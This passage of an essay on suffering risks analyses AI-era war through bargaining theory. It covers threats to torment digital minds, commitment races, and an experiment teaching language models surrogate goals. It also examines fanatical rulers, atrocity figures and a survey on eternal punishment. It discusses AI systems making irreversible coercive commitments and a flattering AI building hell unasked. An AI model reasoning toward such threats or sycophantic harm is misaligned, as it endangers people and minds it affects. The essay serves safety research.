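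The outcome depends on the size and speed of the change. If A's chance were going to rise only to 0.65, B could expect at least 31.5 from waiting and would keep the peace. More time would also help, since the blocs could share out more of the units first. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational powers may be able to bargain their way through gradual shifts. Sudden shifts are more dangerous, partly because the declining side has less time to rearm or find allies. Goldstein gives Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of an attack meant to prevent a shift in power.

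Goldstein writes about war between humanity and AI systems with conflicting goals. He expects those systems to become more powerful quickly, because more data and computing power make AI more capable, some abilities appear abruptly, and AI may speed up its own development. The same trends would create a commitment problem between two blocs only if one pulled ahead, since the odds of victory might not change if both improved at the same pace. By this argument, the most dangerous case is the sudden domination by one project that MacAskill and Hadshar describe. Clifton accepts that a dominant power, once established, would make conflict less likely, but its rivals would have strong reason to attack before it became dominant.

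Some bargains change the balance of power between the sides that make them. Goldstein mentions the Golan Heights in 1967, where holding the high ground gave a decisive military advantage. Computer chips and data centres could pose the same problem for automated blocs, because the side that received more of them could build a stronger army and demand the rest.

AI might also give states a way to make binding promises, which they now lack. In a 2026 agenda on bargaining between AI systems, the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that such systems could make credible commitments by appointing subordinate AIs whose instructions others can audit. In the example above, A might place B's 40 units under the protection of machines that B had inspected and that A could not recall. A government probably would not give up control of a weapon like this, and B would have to be sure that the machines it inspected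 were the ones A deployed.

### Blattman's five causes of war

In *Why We Fight* (2022), the economist Christopher Blattman sorts the reasons rivals fail to settle into five types: unchecked interests, intangible incentives, uncertainty, commitment problems and misperceptions. Automation could affect all of them, and not always for the worse. Its effect on commitment problems depends mainly on whether AI causes sudden shifts in power or gives rivals better ways to commit themselves to agreements.

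Leaders have unchecked interests when they do not bear the costs of war, or when they profit from it. Suppose war would give A's ruler emergency powers worth 25 units to him. If war would cost each side 10 units, he would refuse any settlement that gave A less than 75, and B would offer no more than 70, so they could not reach a deal. If each side's costs were only 2, a private gain of just over 4 units would prevent a deal. A ruler with robot soldiers would also answer to fewer bereaved families.

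George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) contains the best-known picture of rulers who want war for its own sake. Three blocs, each too strong for the other two to conquer even together, fight endlessly over the territory between them. The war uses up goods that might otherwise make people comfortable and educated enough to overthrow their rulers, and the rulers use the fear it creates to justify their power. The novel illustrates these motives but isn't evidence that real governments have them. A government that no longer depended on its workers would have less use for such a war, but it might still want an enemy to hold the loyalty of the officers and engineers it did need.

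Intangible incentives include glory, revenge and the satisfaction of fighting for a cause. They act like a private gain from war, and cheap machines make them easier to act on. A fanatic may value victory so highly that no division of what is in dispute is acceptable. Machines have no honour to avenge unless their training produces something like it. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers this possible in its beginner's guide, because selection pressures like those that made people vengeful could also act on AI systems.

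Uncertainty about who would win is likely to increase. Governments can count tanks and know from long experience what tanks do. Goldstein argues that the military strength of AI is much harder to judge, because test scores don't translate into a chance of victory, systems behave unpredictably in new conditions, and there are no earlier AI wars to learn from. This uncertainty also makes bluffing more effective. His argument applies less strongly to two blocs with similar technology, which would understand each other's machines better than humanity might understand an alien opponent. AI could also improve forecasts, and a simulator that both sides trusted would remove much of the uncertainty, but each side would have to enter its military secrets into it.

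Misperceptions are mistakes that better reasoning could have avoided, such as overconfidence or reading hostile intent into an accident. AI advisers might correct them, or might flatter a leader who rewards agreement. Speed is another concern, because an automated force that responded in seconds would leave people no time to rule out false alarms. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that US early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. Staff had to assess each one before they could rule it out.

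Another kind of misunderstanding can make a war worse once it has begun. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies limit their wars by tacitly respecting conspicuous boundaries, such as a coastline or the distinction between conventional and nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 from a limited war and only 0.1 from a total one, but a side that expects total war does best by waging it too. Two human blocs would both have cities and civilians, so they would keep many of the boundaries that he thinks humans and AI would lack. But automation could blur others. For example, it is unclear whether sinking an unmanned ship is an act of war, or whether a factory that can switch overnight from making tractors to making drones is a civilian target.

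### Alliances and smaller wars

Wars between great powers often begin as conflicts that involve at least one lesser power or armed group. Kempkey and colleagues ask whether such conflicts make war between great powers more likely. They break the danger into a chain of probabilities: great powers have to join on opposing sides, their involvement has to create pressure to escalate, and attempts to calm the situation have to fail.

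Proponents of this view point to several current disputes in which outside states already back one side or are bound by treaty to defend it. A clash between Chinese and Philippine vessels in the South China Sea could trigger the United States' defence treaty with the Philippines. Rival great powers now back India and Pakistan, and at least six foreign states have given material support in Sudan's civil war. The paper calls one of the dangers "chain-ganging", in which allies drag one another into a war that most of them would have avoided.

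The best evidence against this view is the Cold War, which produced dozens of proxy wars and no direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the risk was high and that crisis management contained it, sometimes barely. They credit direct communication between the superpowers, decisions that took hours instead of seconds, a shared understanding of nuclear limits, and loose ties between patrons and the forces they backed.

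The Cold War's clean record is compatible with very different levels of risk, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that great powers join half of all smaller wars on opposing sides, that one in five of those cases creates serious pressure to escalate, and that de-escalation fails 5% of the time. The chance that a given war leads to a great-power war is then 0.5%, and there is an 82% chance that forty such wars will produce none. If de-escalation failed 20% of the time instead, the chance per war would rise to 2%, but there would still be a 45% chance that forty wars would produce no great-power war. A modest decline in crisis management can therefore multiply the danger.

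The authors judge it somewhat likely that AI will raise this risk. They are more confident about the direction of the effect than its size, which they say may be small. They also describe how proxies restrain war. Russia pursued its aims in eastern Ukraine through proxies from 2014 to 2022 without a wider confrontation, and the conflict escalated when it abandoned that approach. Cheap autonomous weapons might help great powers keep their distance in the same way. But the weapons might also help small states change patrons more quickly, and rivals may test a new patron's promises before anyone knows whether it will keep them.

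The effects of automating alliance guarantees are a matter of inference. If a treaty made any attack on one member trigger a response from the others' machines without further orders, enemies could no longer hope that an ally would hesitate, which should deter them. But deterrence could still fail. Kempkey and colleagues cite a study of 58 cases in which great powers had committed themselves to defending an ally, and in 41% of them the commitment did not stop the adversary from escalating. Human leaders can still decide at that point that an island or a border post is not worth a world war, and an automatic guarantee would take that decision away from them. Certainty of support might also embolden a small ally to provoke its neighbours.

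If such guarantees did hold, the likely result would be a stalemate between heavily armed blocs. That would be better than a world war, but it would bring the danger Baumann sees in strong defences, since nobody outside a bloc could restrain the governments inside it.

### Threats to cause suffering

Most wars, however terrible, would not be s-risks. The threshold for a global catastrophe is far lower, and Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, set it at a million deaths. They doubted that autonomous weapons would reach even that threshold in the near term, because of their cost and how fast factories could make them, and worried more about AI in or around nuclear forces. A nuclear war could pass any such threshold, but it would leave fewer people alive to suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk has therefore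 paid particular attention to threats, which can involve deliberately inflicted suffering on whatever scale the threatener can produce.

Suppose bloc B demands 30 units of resources from bloc A, and threatens to create a large number of digital minds and torment them if A refuses. Carrying out the threat would use up 5 units of B's resources, and B thinks there is an 80% chance that A will give in. B's expected gain is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 5 = 23 units, so the threat is worth making despite the 20% chance that B will have to carry it out. B doesn't count the suffering in this calculation because it is indifferent to it. If tormenting twice as many victims would use up twice the resources but raise the chance of success to 90%, B's expected gain would rise to 26 units, and B would threaten the larger number.

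Threats of this kind work only on a power that cares about the victims, so compassion makes a government more vulnerable to them. They also have to be credible. Once A has refused, B gains nothing by tormenting anyone, and a human leader might well relent. To be believed, B has to make itself unable to relent, for example by handing the decision to a machine it cannot overrule. The same ability would let A keep its promises in the earlier example. No law would stop automated states from using it to back threats. Clifton notes that human societies have benefited greatly from enforceable contracts, but that their laws do not usually let people arrange their own punishment for failing to carry out a threat.

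A power that can bind itself also has a reason to do it before anyone else. Clifton calls this a commitment race and illustrates it with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In his version, both score 0 if they both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other scores 1. If the drivers can't coordinate, the game has an equilibrium in which each goes straight one time in ten, so they crash in 1% of games. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel does better, because the other then has to swerve, but if both do it at the same moment they are certain to crash.

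In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource. By the time each can verify what the other has done, neither can back down from demands that total 120%. They could instead promise to withdraw a demand if the other side had made an incompatible one. But a rival who knew about that promise would exploit it by demanding more, so each might prefer to stay inflexible. Close monitoring would let a country notice its rival building a doomsday device in time to object, but it could also encourage irreversible commitments because, as Clifton observes, a driver in a game of chicken has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if nobody can see it happen.

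All this requires several unusual conditions, including a threatener able to create suffering on a vast scale, a target who cares about it, and a commitment that neither side can undo. A reviewer of the Center on Long-Term Risk's preface for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, agreed that conflict and threats were the most plausible route to the worst s-risks. He saw few other plausible routes, because an AI with no moral concerns would have little reason to want people to suffer. But he thought other AI safety research would do more good unless one gave overwhelming priority to preventing suffering.

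### Surrogate goals

The most developed proposal for making threats less harmful is the surrogate goal, which Baumann introduced in 2017. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) explains it with a business dispute. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's company unless he leaves the local market. Bob has delegated the decision to an AI agent and instructs it to care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to her and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob's company is unharmed.

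Alice would have a reason to resist if Bob's agent refused all threats, but she loses nothing by this arrangement. She also has no reason to prefer it, since both threats work equally well, so the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that the agent should care very slightly more about the substitute. In the case of the two blocs, A's negotiating system would treat B wasting 5 units of its own resources as at least as serious as B spending 5 units to torment digital minds. B could press its demand just as hard, and nobody would suffer if A refused.

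Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could follow such a rule. They wrote 101 scenarios, each pairing an ordinary threat with a threat to burn money that cost the threatener the same, and measured whether a model gave in to both equally often. Explaining the idea to the model worked poorly. Training it on suitable examples worked much better, as did a three-step procedure. In separate requests, the model checked whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money, rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and responded to the rewritten version. The last request left out the original threat because including it might have made the model less likely to give in, since that threat was harmless.

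The researchers also tested whether the models would start protecting money in general. In 1,216 further scenarios, money was at risk of burning for reasons unrelated to threats, such as a bush fire. The three-step procedure changed the models' behaviour by at most 1–5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for the trained models. These results are encouraging, but the test was narrow. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all long superseded by 2026, and they could only choose whether to give in.

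The method would be harder to apply in real disputes. A target might respond in many ways, such as with sanctions or a counterattack, and it is not obvious what the equivalent response to a harmless threat would be. A threat against one country may also involve a third country, which the substitute would leave out. Most importantly, the threatener has to believe that the target cares about the substitute. An AI system might prove this by letting others inspect its workings, but a president cannot, and a president who kept the power to overrule the system would undermine its proof. The method also would not work against a ruler who wants the victims to suffer, since that ruler would not accept a harmless substitute.

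Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to the way parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Simulated war is another. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one AI demands half of a prize and another demands 80%, with a doomsday device to enforce its demand. They keep their demands but agree to fight without the device if bargaining fails. The agreement would rule out the worst way of fighting but would not prevent the conflict. The Center compares such arrangements to replacing a battle between armies with single combat between champions.

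Parties may reject an arrangement even if it would benefit all of them. If it makes conflict less harmful, each party may be tempted to demand more, and the others may refuse to take part for that reason. They may also insist on different arrangements and so still have no agreement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies AI systems that can base their decisions on each other's inner workings. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the paper proves that each system would choose to take part under certain conditions, and that none would end up worse off than if it had conceded everything the others demanded. The proof assumes, among other things, that each system can verify how the others would have behaved in different circumstances, which governments have never been able to do.

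The Center expects that highly advanced AI systems will probably adopt such methods without help, but it worries that early mistakes could rule them out. For example, surrogate goals may work only if a party adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. A sensible safety rule could also prevent their use. If developers forbade an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war then killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

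### War between space settlements

Torres's 2018 article *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks* applies the worry about rivalry to the distant future. Torres argues that people who settle other worlds would evolve, and deliberately alter their bodies and minds, until they became different species with different ideologies. They would have trouble understanding one another's intentions. The distances between them would prevent any common government from keeping the peace, and deterrence would be unreliable among so many powers with such destructive weapons. Each settlement would therefore have reason to strike first, and all would live in constant war or fear of it.

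In the bargaining model, distance between settlements worsens both uncertainty and commitment problems. The nearest star system is more than four light years away, so a question and its answer would take over eight years, and information about a rival's strength would be at least four years old when it arrived. A settlement could grow much stronger before its neighbours knew. If settlements had trillions of inhabitants, wars between them could cause suffering on the scale of an s-risk, though a quick annihilation would cause less than a long occupation or a campaign of threats.

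*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the reply that rejects this Hobbesian picture, warns that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. The bargaining model suggests a more specific objection. If attacking across such distances is slow and uses a lot of resources, both sides lose heavily by fighting, and a wide range of peace agreements would leave both better off than war. Settlements with the resources of a whole star system might also have little worth fighting over. MacAskill's suggestion that distance could favour defenders supports the same objection. Torres's conclusion therefore depends on attack being easy, for example because a single fast projectile could destroy a settlement without warning. Nobody knows whether attack would be easy. If it were not, Baumann's worry about unreachable tyrannies would replace Torres's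 worry about war.

Torres recommends delaying the settlement of other worlds for as long as possible, but also identifies a problem that would make the delay hard to maintain. Every power capable of reaching other worlds would have to hold back and trust the rest to do the same. A bloc that broke the agreement could gain the resources to dominate those that kept it, so without a way to enforce the delay, each power would have reason to settle first.

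## The view that cruel or fanatical rulers are the greater danger

A ruler who threatens to torment digital minds to win territory would prefer not to carry out the threat. Other rulers might want their victims to suffer even if they gained nothing else by it. David Althaus, who made the early case for s-risk research with Lukas Gloor, wrote about such rulers with Tobias Baumann in 2020. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), he and his co-authors conclude that the worst futures may come from fanatics who control intent-aligned AI rather than from AI that obeys nobody.

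People who hold this view argue that technology changes the causes of harm. Most deaths today come from disease, old age and accidents, which nobody wants, and deaths from infection and starvation have fallen sharply since 1800 as people learned to prevent them. A civilisation with far more control over nature could prevent most of the harm that nobody wants. The remaining harm would depend increasingly on powerful people's terminal preferences, meaning what they want for its own sake. If some of them wanted others to suffer, better technology would help them cause that suffering.

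In an earlier post, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus adds that cruel or fanatical rulers would be hard to buy off. Suppose a ruler runs an economy on digital minds, and a method that makes them suffer raises output by 2%. Anyone who cares about those minds could offer the ruler 3% of output to use a painless method, and both would gain. But if the ruler also values the suffering itself as much as 40% of output, the offer would have to exceed 42%. If he thinks punishing them is a sacred duty, no offer would persuade him. Althaus accepts that suffering as a by-product could still be vast, and says he probably worries about it more than most people who work on s-risks.

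### Malevolent traits and the route to power

Althaus and his co-authors call people malevolent if they score high on psychopathy (a lack of empathy and remorse), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and sadism (pleasure in others' pain). Sadism bears most directly on s-risks, but the other three traits may do more to help someone gain power. They suggest that narcissism leads people to found ideologies or remake existing ones in their own image, while psychopathy and Machiavellianism help them use the violence needed to lead a ruthless movement. The ideology gives them devoted followers who fail to see what their leader is like.

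A rare trait can become fairly common among rulers if people who have it are more likely to gain power. If 1% of people were malevolent, and each was ten times as likely as others to gain power, about 9% of rulers would be malevolent. Nobody knows the real multiplier. Lenin, Mao and the leaders of the Iranian Revolution took power by force, and Hitler tried to do so before he turned to elections, but ambitious people who are neither cruel nor fanatical also stage coups. Proponents of this view concede that malevolent and fanatical people might be only somewhat more likely to attempt one, particularly if AI lets plotters seize power with little bloodshed. They are more concerned about what such people would do afterwards.

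The historical evidence on personality is weak. Althaus and his co-authors attribute highly malevolent traits to Stalin, Mao, Hitler and Pol Pot, but they acknowledge that many people, including many non-communists, doubt this about Mao. They also consider most existing tests for these traits almost useless for screening people who seek power. Because all four dictators were also fanatics, it is impossible to tell from their careers how much of the harm came from character and how much from belief.

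Malevolence and fanaticism differ in ways that matter for the far future. Malevolent people are usually self-centred, while many fanatics are willing to die for their cause. Some sadists wish they were different, and many would be satisfied with a few victims within reach. Fanatics are more likely to approve of their own hatreds on reflection and to want the whole world to conform to them. On this view, fanaticism is therefore likely to produce more systematic and ambitious cruelty.

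State or military capture of advanced automation might increase the danger from cruel rulers more than the danger from fanatical ones, although fanatics would still have larger ambitions. Cruel rulers without a cause have always had trouble finding enough people to carry out their wishes, and ideology has been one of the main ways to recruit such people. If machines did the work of guards and soldiers, these rulers would no longer need to find believers to do it.

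### Three marks of fanaticism

Althaus and his co-authors identify ideological fanaticism by three characteristics that reinforce one another:

- absolute certainty about facts and morals, usually based on a scripture, a party or a leader that followers believe cannot err;
- a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them";
- a willingness to use any means, including extreme violence.

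The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia in the late 1970s, taught that their organisation could not make mistakes. Fanatics can come to see even people with nearly the same beliefs as enemies. Stalin had Trotskyists shot, and the jihadist group ISIS murdered Muslims it thought insufficiently pious. Violence then seems justified to fanatics because they believe victory would bring utopia and defeat would leave evil in charge.

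The most dangerous cases combine a refusal to revise beliefs, hatred of an enemy and acceptance of violence. A hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi", who holds Nazi beliefs but updates them on evidence, might be argued out of them. People with no hatred of an enemy have no motive for mass harm, and hateful people who reject violence do little damage. Strong conviction alone is not enough. Martin Luther King Jr. held views that were radical for his time, but he listened to evidence, worked with people of other races and opposed violence.

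By this standard, the authors estimate that 500 million to one billion people are fanatics, or 6–12% of the world's population. They rely mostly on surveys about support for political or religious violence, many of them ten to twenty years old, and they say the number depends heavily on how fanaticism is defined. Far fewer people live under fanatical governments. In early 2026, the authors counted three authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), with about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output.

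### Deaths from mass violence since 1800

As historical evidence, Althaus and his co-authors list 116 atrocities since 1800 that killed more than 100,000 people each and about 266 million in total. The ten worst killed 181 million, or 68% of that total. In their view, fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten. The exceptions are King Leopold II's rule in the Congo, where greed was the main motive, and the First World War, which they attribute mainly to competition between great powers.

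They also sorted deaths by type of regime and by motive. As they explain in a footnote, this analysis covers only events with more than 500,000 deaths, which account for 253 million of the 266 million total. They report that totalitarian regimes caused 153 million of those deaths (60%) and fanatical actors of all kinds caused 174 million (69%).

| Who caused the deaths | Deaths | Share of 253 million | Share of 266 million |
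|---|---|---|---|
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 million | 60% | 58% |
| Authoritarian regimes | 76 million | 30% | 29% |
| Fanatical actors, under any regime | 174 million | 69% | 65% |
| Non-fanatical actors | 40 million | 16% | 15% |

The choice of base changes little. The shares in the last column are minimums, because some of the smaller events left unsorted may belong in each row. The table also leaves about 39 million deaths as neither fanatical nor non-fanatical, so the line between the two is less sharp than it appears from the percentages.

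Many of the entries depend on judgement. The list counts the Second World War as three events, though it could have been treated as one. Ranking events by the share of humanity killed would probably have brought the Napoleonic Wars into the top ten and reduced the fanatical cases from eight to seven. The list counts deaths from deliberate violence for the 20th century, but for some 19th-century events with poor records it also includes deaths from hunger and disease. By the paper's estimate, only about half the deaths in the Taiping Rebellion, a religious war in China that killed more than 20 million people, came directly from violence.

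They are confident that their main finding survives such changes. They point out that the Second World War, Stalin's Soviet Union, Mao's China and the Taiping Rebellion almost certainly account for more than 100 million deaths. One hundred million is 55% of the deaths in the ten worst events, but only 38% of all 266 million. To show that fanaticism contributed to most deaths from mass violence, they must either use higher figures for these four events or include some of the less certain cases.

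Excluding accidental famines is more contentious. The list includes the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s on the grounds that Stalin deliberately made it worse. It leaves out famines in British India, which killed 25–30 million people, and the famine after Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million. Adding 30 million deaths for each would raise the total from 253 million to 313 million. Fanatics would then account for 65% of the deaths if Mao's famine counted as fanatical and 56% if it did not. Both figures are still majorities, but the exclusion favours the paper's conclusion.

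The figures exclude accidental deaths because they are meant to show what killers wanted. This does not make the finding circular, since people also kill deliberately for land, money or personal power. But a deliberate killing does not prove that the killer valued the victim's death for its own sake. Soldiers kill to win wars, and Stalin's purges removed possible rivals. The figures therefore show that fanatics have killed a great many people, but not that they wanted suffering as an end.

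Deaths are also an imperfect measure of suffering. The paper gives the example of North Korea, which has caused a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades while most of its 26 million people live in misery. Nearly half are malnourished, and guards in state prison camps use torture and forced labour. South Koreans are more than 20 times richer. The paper treats the divided peninsula almost as a natural experiment on fanaticism. Others see it as evidence about institutions, but the paper argues that Kim Il Sung's ideology shaped the North's institutions. The two countries also had different allies and economic systems, so the comparison cannot isolate any one cause.

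### Why the authors stress values over regime type

Most people who write about permanent tyranny, including Bryan Caplan and Stephen Clare, focus on totalitarian government rather than fanaticism. The death figures give little reason to prefer fanaticism as the explanation, because the two categories overlap heavily. Totalitarian regimes caused 138 million of the 174 million deaths that Althaus and his co-authors attribute to fanatics, and only 15 million other deaths. All other regimes and armed groups caused 100 million deaths, of which about 36 million are attributed to fanatics.

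The argument therefore relies on the order of events. Hitler set out his racial certainties and his case for violence in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, eight years before he took power. Lenin called for a war of extermination in 1906. On this view, fanatics build totalitarian states because they cannot allow people they consider evil to vote, speak or enjoy equal rights. But these examples all concern fanatics who gained power, so they do not show how often fanatics fail, or how often a regime that began with other aims later adopted a fanatical ideology to justify itself.

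Another argument is that an obedient superintelligent AI might let one person do enormous harm without controlling a state, which was impossible in the past. A world without totalitarian governments could therefore still be at risk from a single fanatic. This implies that in a state that controls advanced automation, the ruler's values could matter more than the constitution.

One hope is that AI would improve those values. Some researchers have suggested that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, instead of on their present wishes. Those who see fanatical rulers as the greater danger doubt that this would help. They imagine a theocratic leader in 2040 who has overseen the torture and execution of thousands and now controls a superintelligent AI. To change his mind, the AI would have to persuade him that his life's work was a series of pointless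 crimes. He might never have wanted to learn that, and the person he wishes he were might be even more devout and unyielding. An AI that served his deepest wishes could instead make the world fit his beliefs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, suggested that a group careful enough to build such a system might also be humble enough to let it reflect on everyone's values. The paper argues in response that fanatics could steal the technology without acquiring that humility. It also accepts that a well-designed procedure might work on some fanatics, who might agree to it if they were sure more knowledge would prove them right.

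### Fanatics in war

Fanaticism also makes bargaining fail more often. Of the five general causes of war, Althaus and his co-authors think it worsens all except uncertainty about the other side's strength and resolve.

The clearest case is a sacred value, which its holders refuse to trade for anything, such as a holy city they believe God forbids them to divide. Religious extremists assassinated Egyptian president Anwar Sadat and Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin for seeking compromise. Belief in an afterlife can also make deterrence fail, because a threat of death means little to someone who expects paradise.

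Fanatics' threats may also be easier to believe than their promises, because an enemy that considers its opponents evil has an obvious motive to hurt them and little reason to keep its word. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands, partly because it feared he would use them to demand more, and he invaded. Two years later Hitler broke his non-aggression pact with Stalin. A fanatical power might therefore be unable to secure peace by making promises, even when it wanted peace.

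Overconfidence adds to the danger. ISIS set out to conquer territory in Iraq and Syria in 2014 with an annual budget of perhaps about $2 billion, while the United States, one of its opponents, spent hundreds of billions on its military. Ordinary people may also want a war as much as their leaders do. Tens of thousands of volunteers travelled from more than 80 countries to join ISIS.

### Retribution

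Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that their suffering is good in itself. Most people hold this view to some degree, but they usually apply it only to a small number of serious criminals and reject extreme or endless pain. Fanaticism can remove both limits. Fanatics count more people as wrongdoers, sometimes everyone who disagrees with them, and consider these wrongdoers beyond redemption.

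Torturers in the Nazi camps, Stalin's Gulag, Mao's labour camps and the Khmer Rouge prison at Tuol Sleng had practical aims, such as extracting confessions and frightening other people. But Althaus and his co-authors think the cruelty often exceeded what those aims required, and infer that many perpetrators also wanted to punish their victims. Historians would have to examine particular cases to test that inference, since frightened or careless officials may also torture more than their superiors need.

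Proponents of this view fear that a future regime might build something like hell. They emphasise that they know of no serious theologian who has proposed this, and that most believers would consider it blasphemous for people to take over divine judgement. They worry instead about confused or wilful misreadings of scripture. A fanatic might decide to make scripture literally true, much as ISIS fought over the unimportant Syrian town of Dabiq because a prophecy placed a final battle there. A flattering AI might create, unasked, the heaven and hell that its user expected to find. A secular regime could do the same by punishing traitors or counter-revolutionaries endlessly.

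A fanatical regime might keep punishing people even after victory. During the French Revolution's Terror and Mao's Cultural Revolution, people proved their loyalty by demanding ever harsher measures, and anyone who urged restraint risked being called a traitor. A regime caught in this competition would keep finding new enemies. Proponents of this view consider this one of their more far-fetched possibilities.

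Even endless punishment would reach the scale of an s-risk only after a very long time, or if the regime could copy minds. If a regime condemned 1% of the people now alive, or 80 million, their suffering would take almost 44,000 years to reach the benchmark of 3.5 trillion person-years, though this calculation doesn't account for how extreme the pain would be.

### A survey on eternal punishment

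To find out how common such wishes are, Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They analysed the answers of 1,084, about a third. The rest failed attention checks, did not say they had answered completely honestly, gave no valid age, or gave percentages that added up to well over 100%.

Respondents rated their agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale. One was that if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish the evil forever. The others were that the world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, and that the respondent would create such a system. Respondents also said how long the most evil people should suffer such pain and what share of humanity deserves it forever. The analysis focused on people who agreed with a statement, chose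 "Forever" for the duration and put the share at 1% or more.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| People should create hell if it does not exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system of eternal pain | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Combining the questions was sensible because many people contradicted themselves. In Pakistan, 51% agreed that people should create hell, but only 25% both agreed and chose "Forever", and 10.5% also met the 1% condition. The Pakistani sample was the least reliable, since only 13% of the people surveyed there passed the initial checks. The 1% condition would catch few careless answers, because almost any random point on a 0 to 100% scale exceeds it.

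The samples do not represent their countries. Respondents came from paid online panels, where people earn more per hour by answering quickly. The main British and American samples came from a panel called Prolific and those from the other four countries came from another, Positly, so some of the difference between countries may reflect the panels. In the American Prolific sample, 39% of respondents were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% in an American sample from Positly, which was closer to the national figure. Translation may also have changed the meaning of some questions, although the translators were professionals.

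The wording probably encouraged agreement, because a statement about "deserving people" assumes that some people deserve unbearable pain. According to the paper, many respondents may only have been expressing strong disapproval of evil. Among the 748 people who passed stricter checks, the answers were similar but somewhat less punitive.

People who wanted to create hell also tended to score higher on sadism, with a correlation of 0.25, and on several questions about fanaticism, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.37. These links are modest, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They fit the authors' view that sadists and fanatics are more likely to want extreme punishment, but they do not show that most people who wanted to create hell were sadists or fanatics.

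None of this shows what a ruler would do. Agreeing with a statement takes a few seconds and has no consequences, while a ruler would have to give orders, find people to carry them out and live with the results. The paper argues that AI could make ruling much more like agreeing with a statement, since a ruler might only have to tell a machine what he wanted, without ever seeing a victim. It compares this with the crew that bombed Hiroshima, who probably could not have killed the city's inhabitants by hand.

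Suppose that ten powers have automated forces, and that each independently has a 15% chance of a ruler who would give the combined answers. The chance that at least one has such a ruler is then 80%. If only one in a hundred such rulers would act on the wish, the chance that at least one of the ten would do so is 1.5%. The result depends largely on the share of such rulers who would act, which the survey did not measure. The survey does suggest that support for endless punishment in principle is not confined to a tiny fringe, at least among people who answer online surveys.

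### Conquerors and liberal states

In the online discussion of the essay, one reader objected that people have committed enormous atrocities without much ideology. The Mongols built an empire through mass slaughter without thinking their enemies evil, so a remedy for fanaticism that prevented another Hitler would not prevent another Genghis Khan. The list of atrocities cannot settle this because it starts in 1800, which leaves out the Mongol conquests and most of the Atlantic slave trade.

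Proponents of this view reply that preventing most of the worst recent atrocities would be a great achievement, and that conquerors pose less of a threat to the far future. A ruler who only wants territory has no reason to torture people forever, and might change his mind or accept a bargain. This argument is persuasive about deliberate torment, but less so about other ways conquerors could cause an s-risk, such as working vast numbers of digital minds without caring whether they suffer.

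The same reader thought that people often blame ideology for wars that would have happened anyway. Germany, for example, resented its treatment after the First World War and might have fought again without the Nazis. The reader preferred to explain atrocities by unequal power, since Mongol armies and European colonisers attacked people who could not resist them. The authors replied that wars are more likely between equals, and that the years from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States was dominant, were unusually peaceful. They also argued that some atrocities, including the Holocaust and Stalin's Great Purge, would plausibly not have happened without fanaticism.

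Both sides have a point, because equal power can encourage war while unequal power exposes the weak to abuse. But the years of American dominance are a short test of unequal power, and they include the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The reader's last argument is harder to answer. Nobody can guarantee that a dominant power will keep its original values, so its current good intentions offer limited protection in the future.

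Another critic pointed to violence by states that consider themselves liberal and rational. In 1965 and 1966 the Indonesian army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people in an anti-communist purge, with encouragement and intelligence from Western governments. By the paper's count, democracies caused less than 3% of deaths, but a count that assigns each death to one type of regime can leave out such foreign help.

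The reply was that fanatical anti-communism had led democracies to betray their own principles. Others in the discussion observed that communists say much the same about Stalin. The cases arguably differ, because American officials had to hide their operations from Congress and the public, whereas Lenin intended power to be concentrated in a single party. A free press and independent courts can also expose such crimes, though in Indonesia this happened too late to help the victims.

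This defence implies that a state's constitution and official creed are poor guides to whether its leaders are fanatical, because it holds that officials of a democracy can act as fanatics when they fight communism. Althaus and his co-authors accept that almost any ideology can take a fanatical form, and they name effective altruism, the movement behind much of the research on s-risks, as one that might.

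## The view that most suffering would be a by-product

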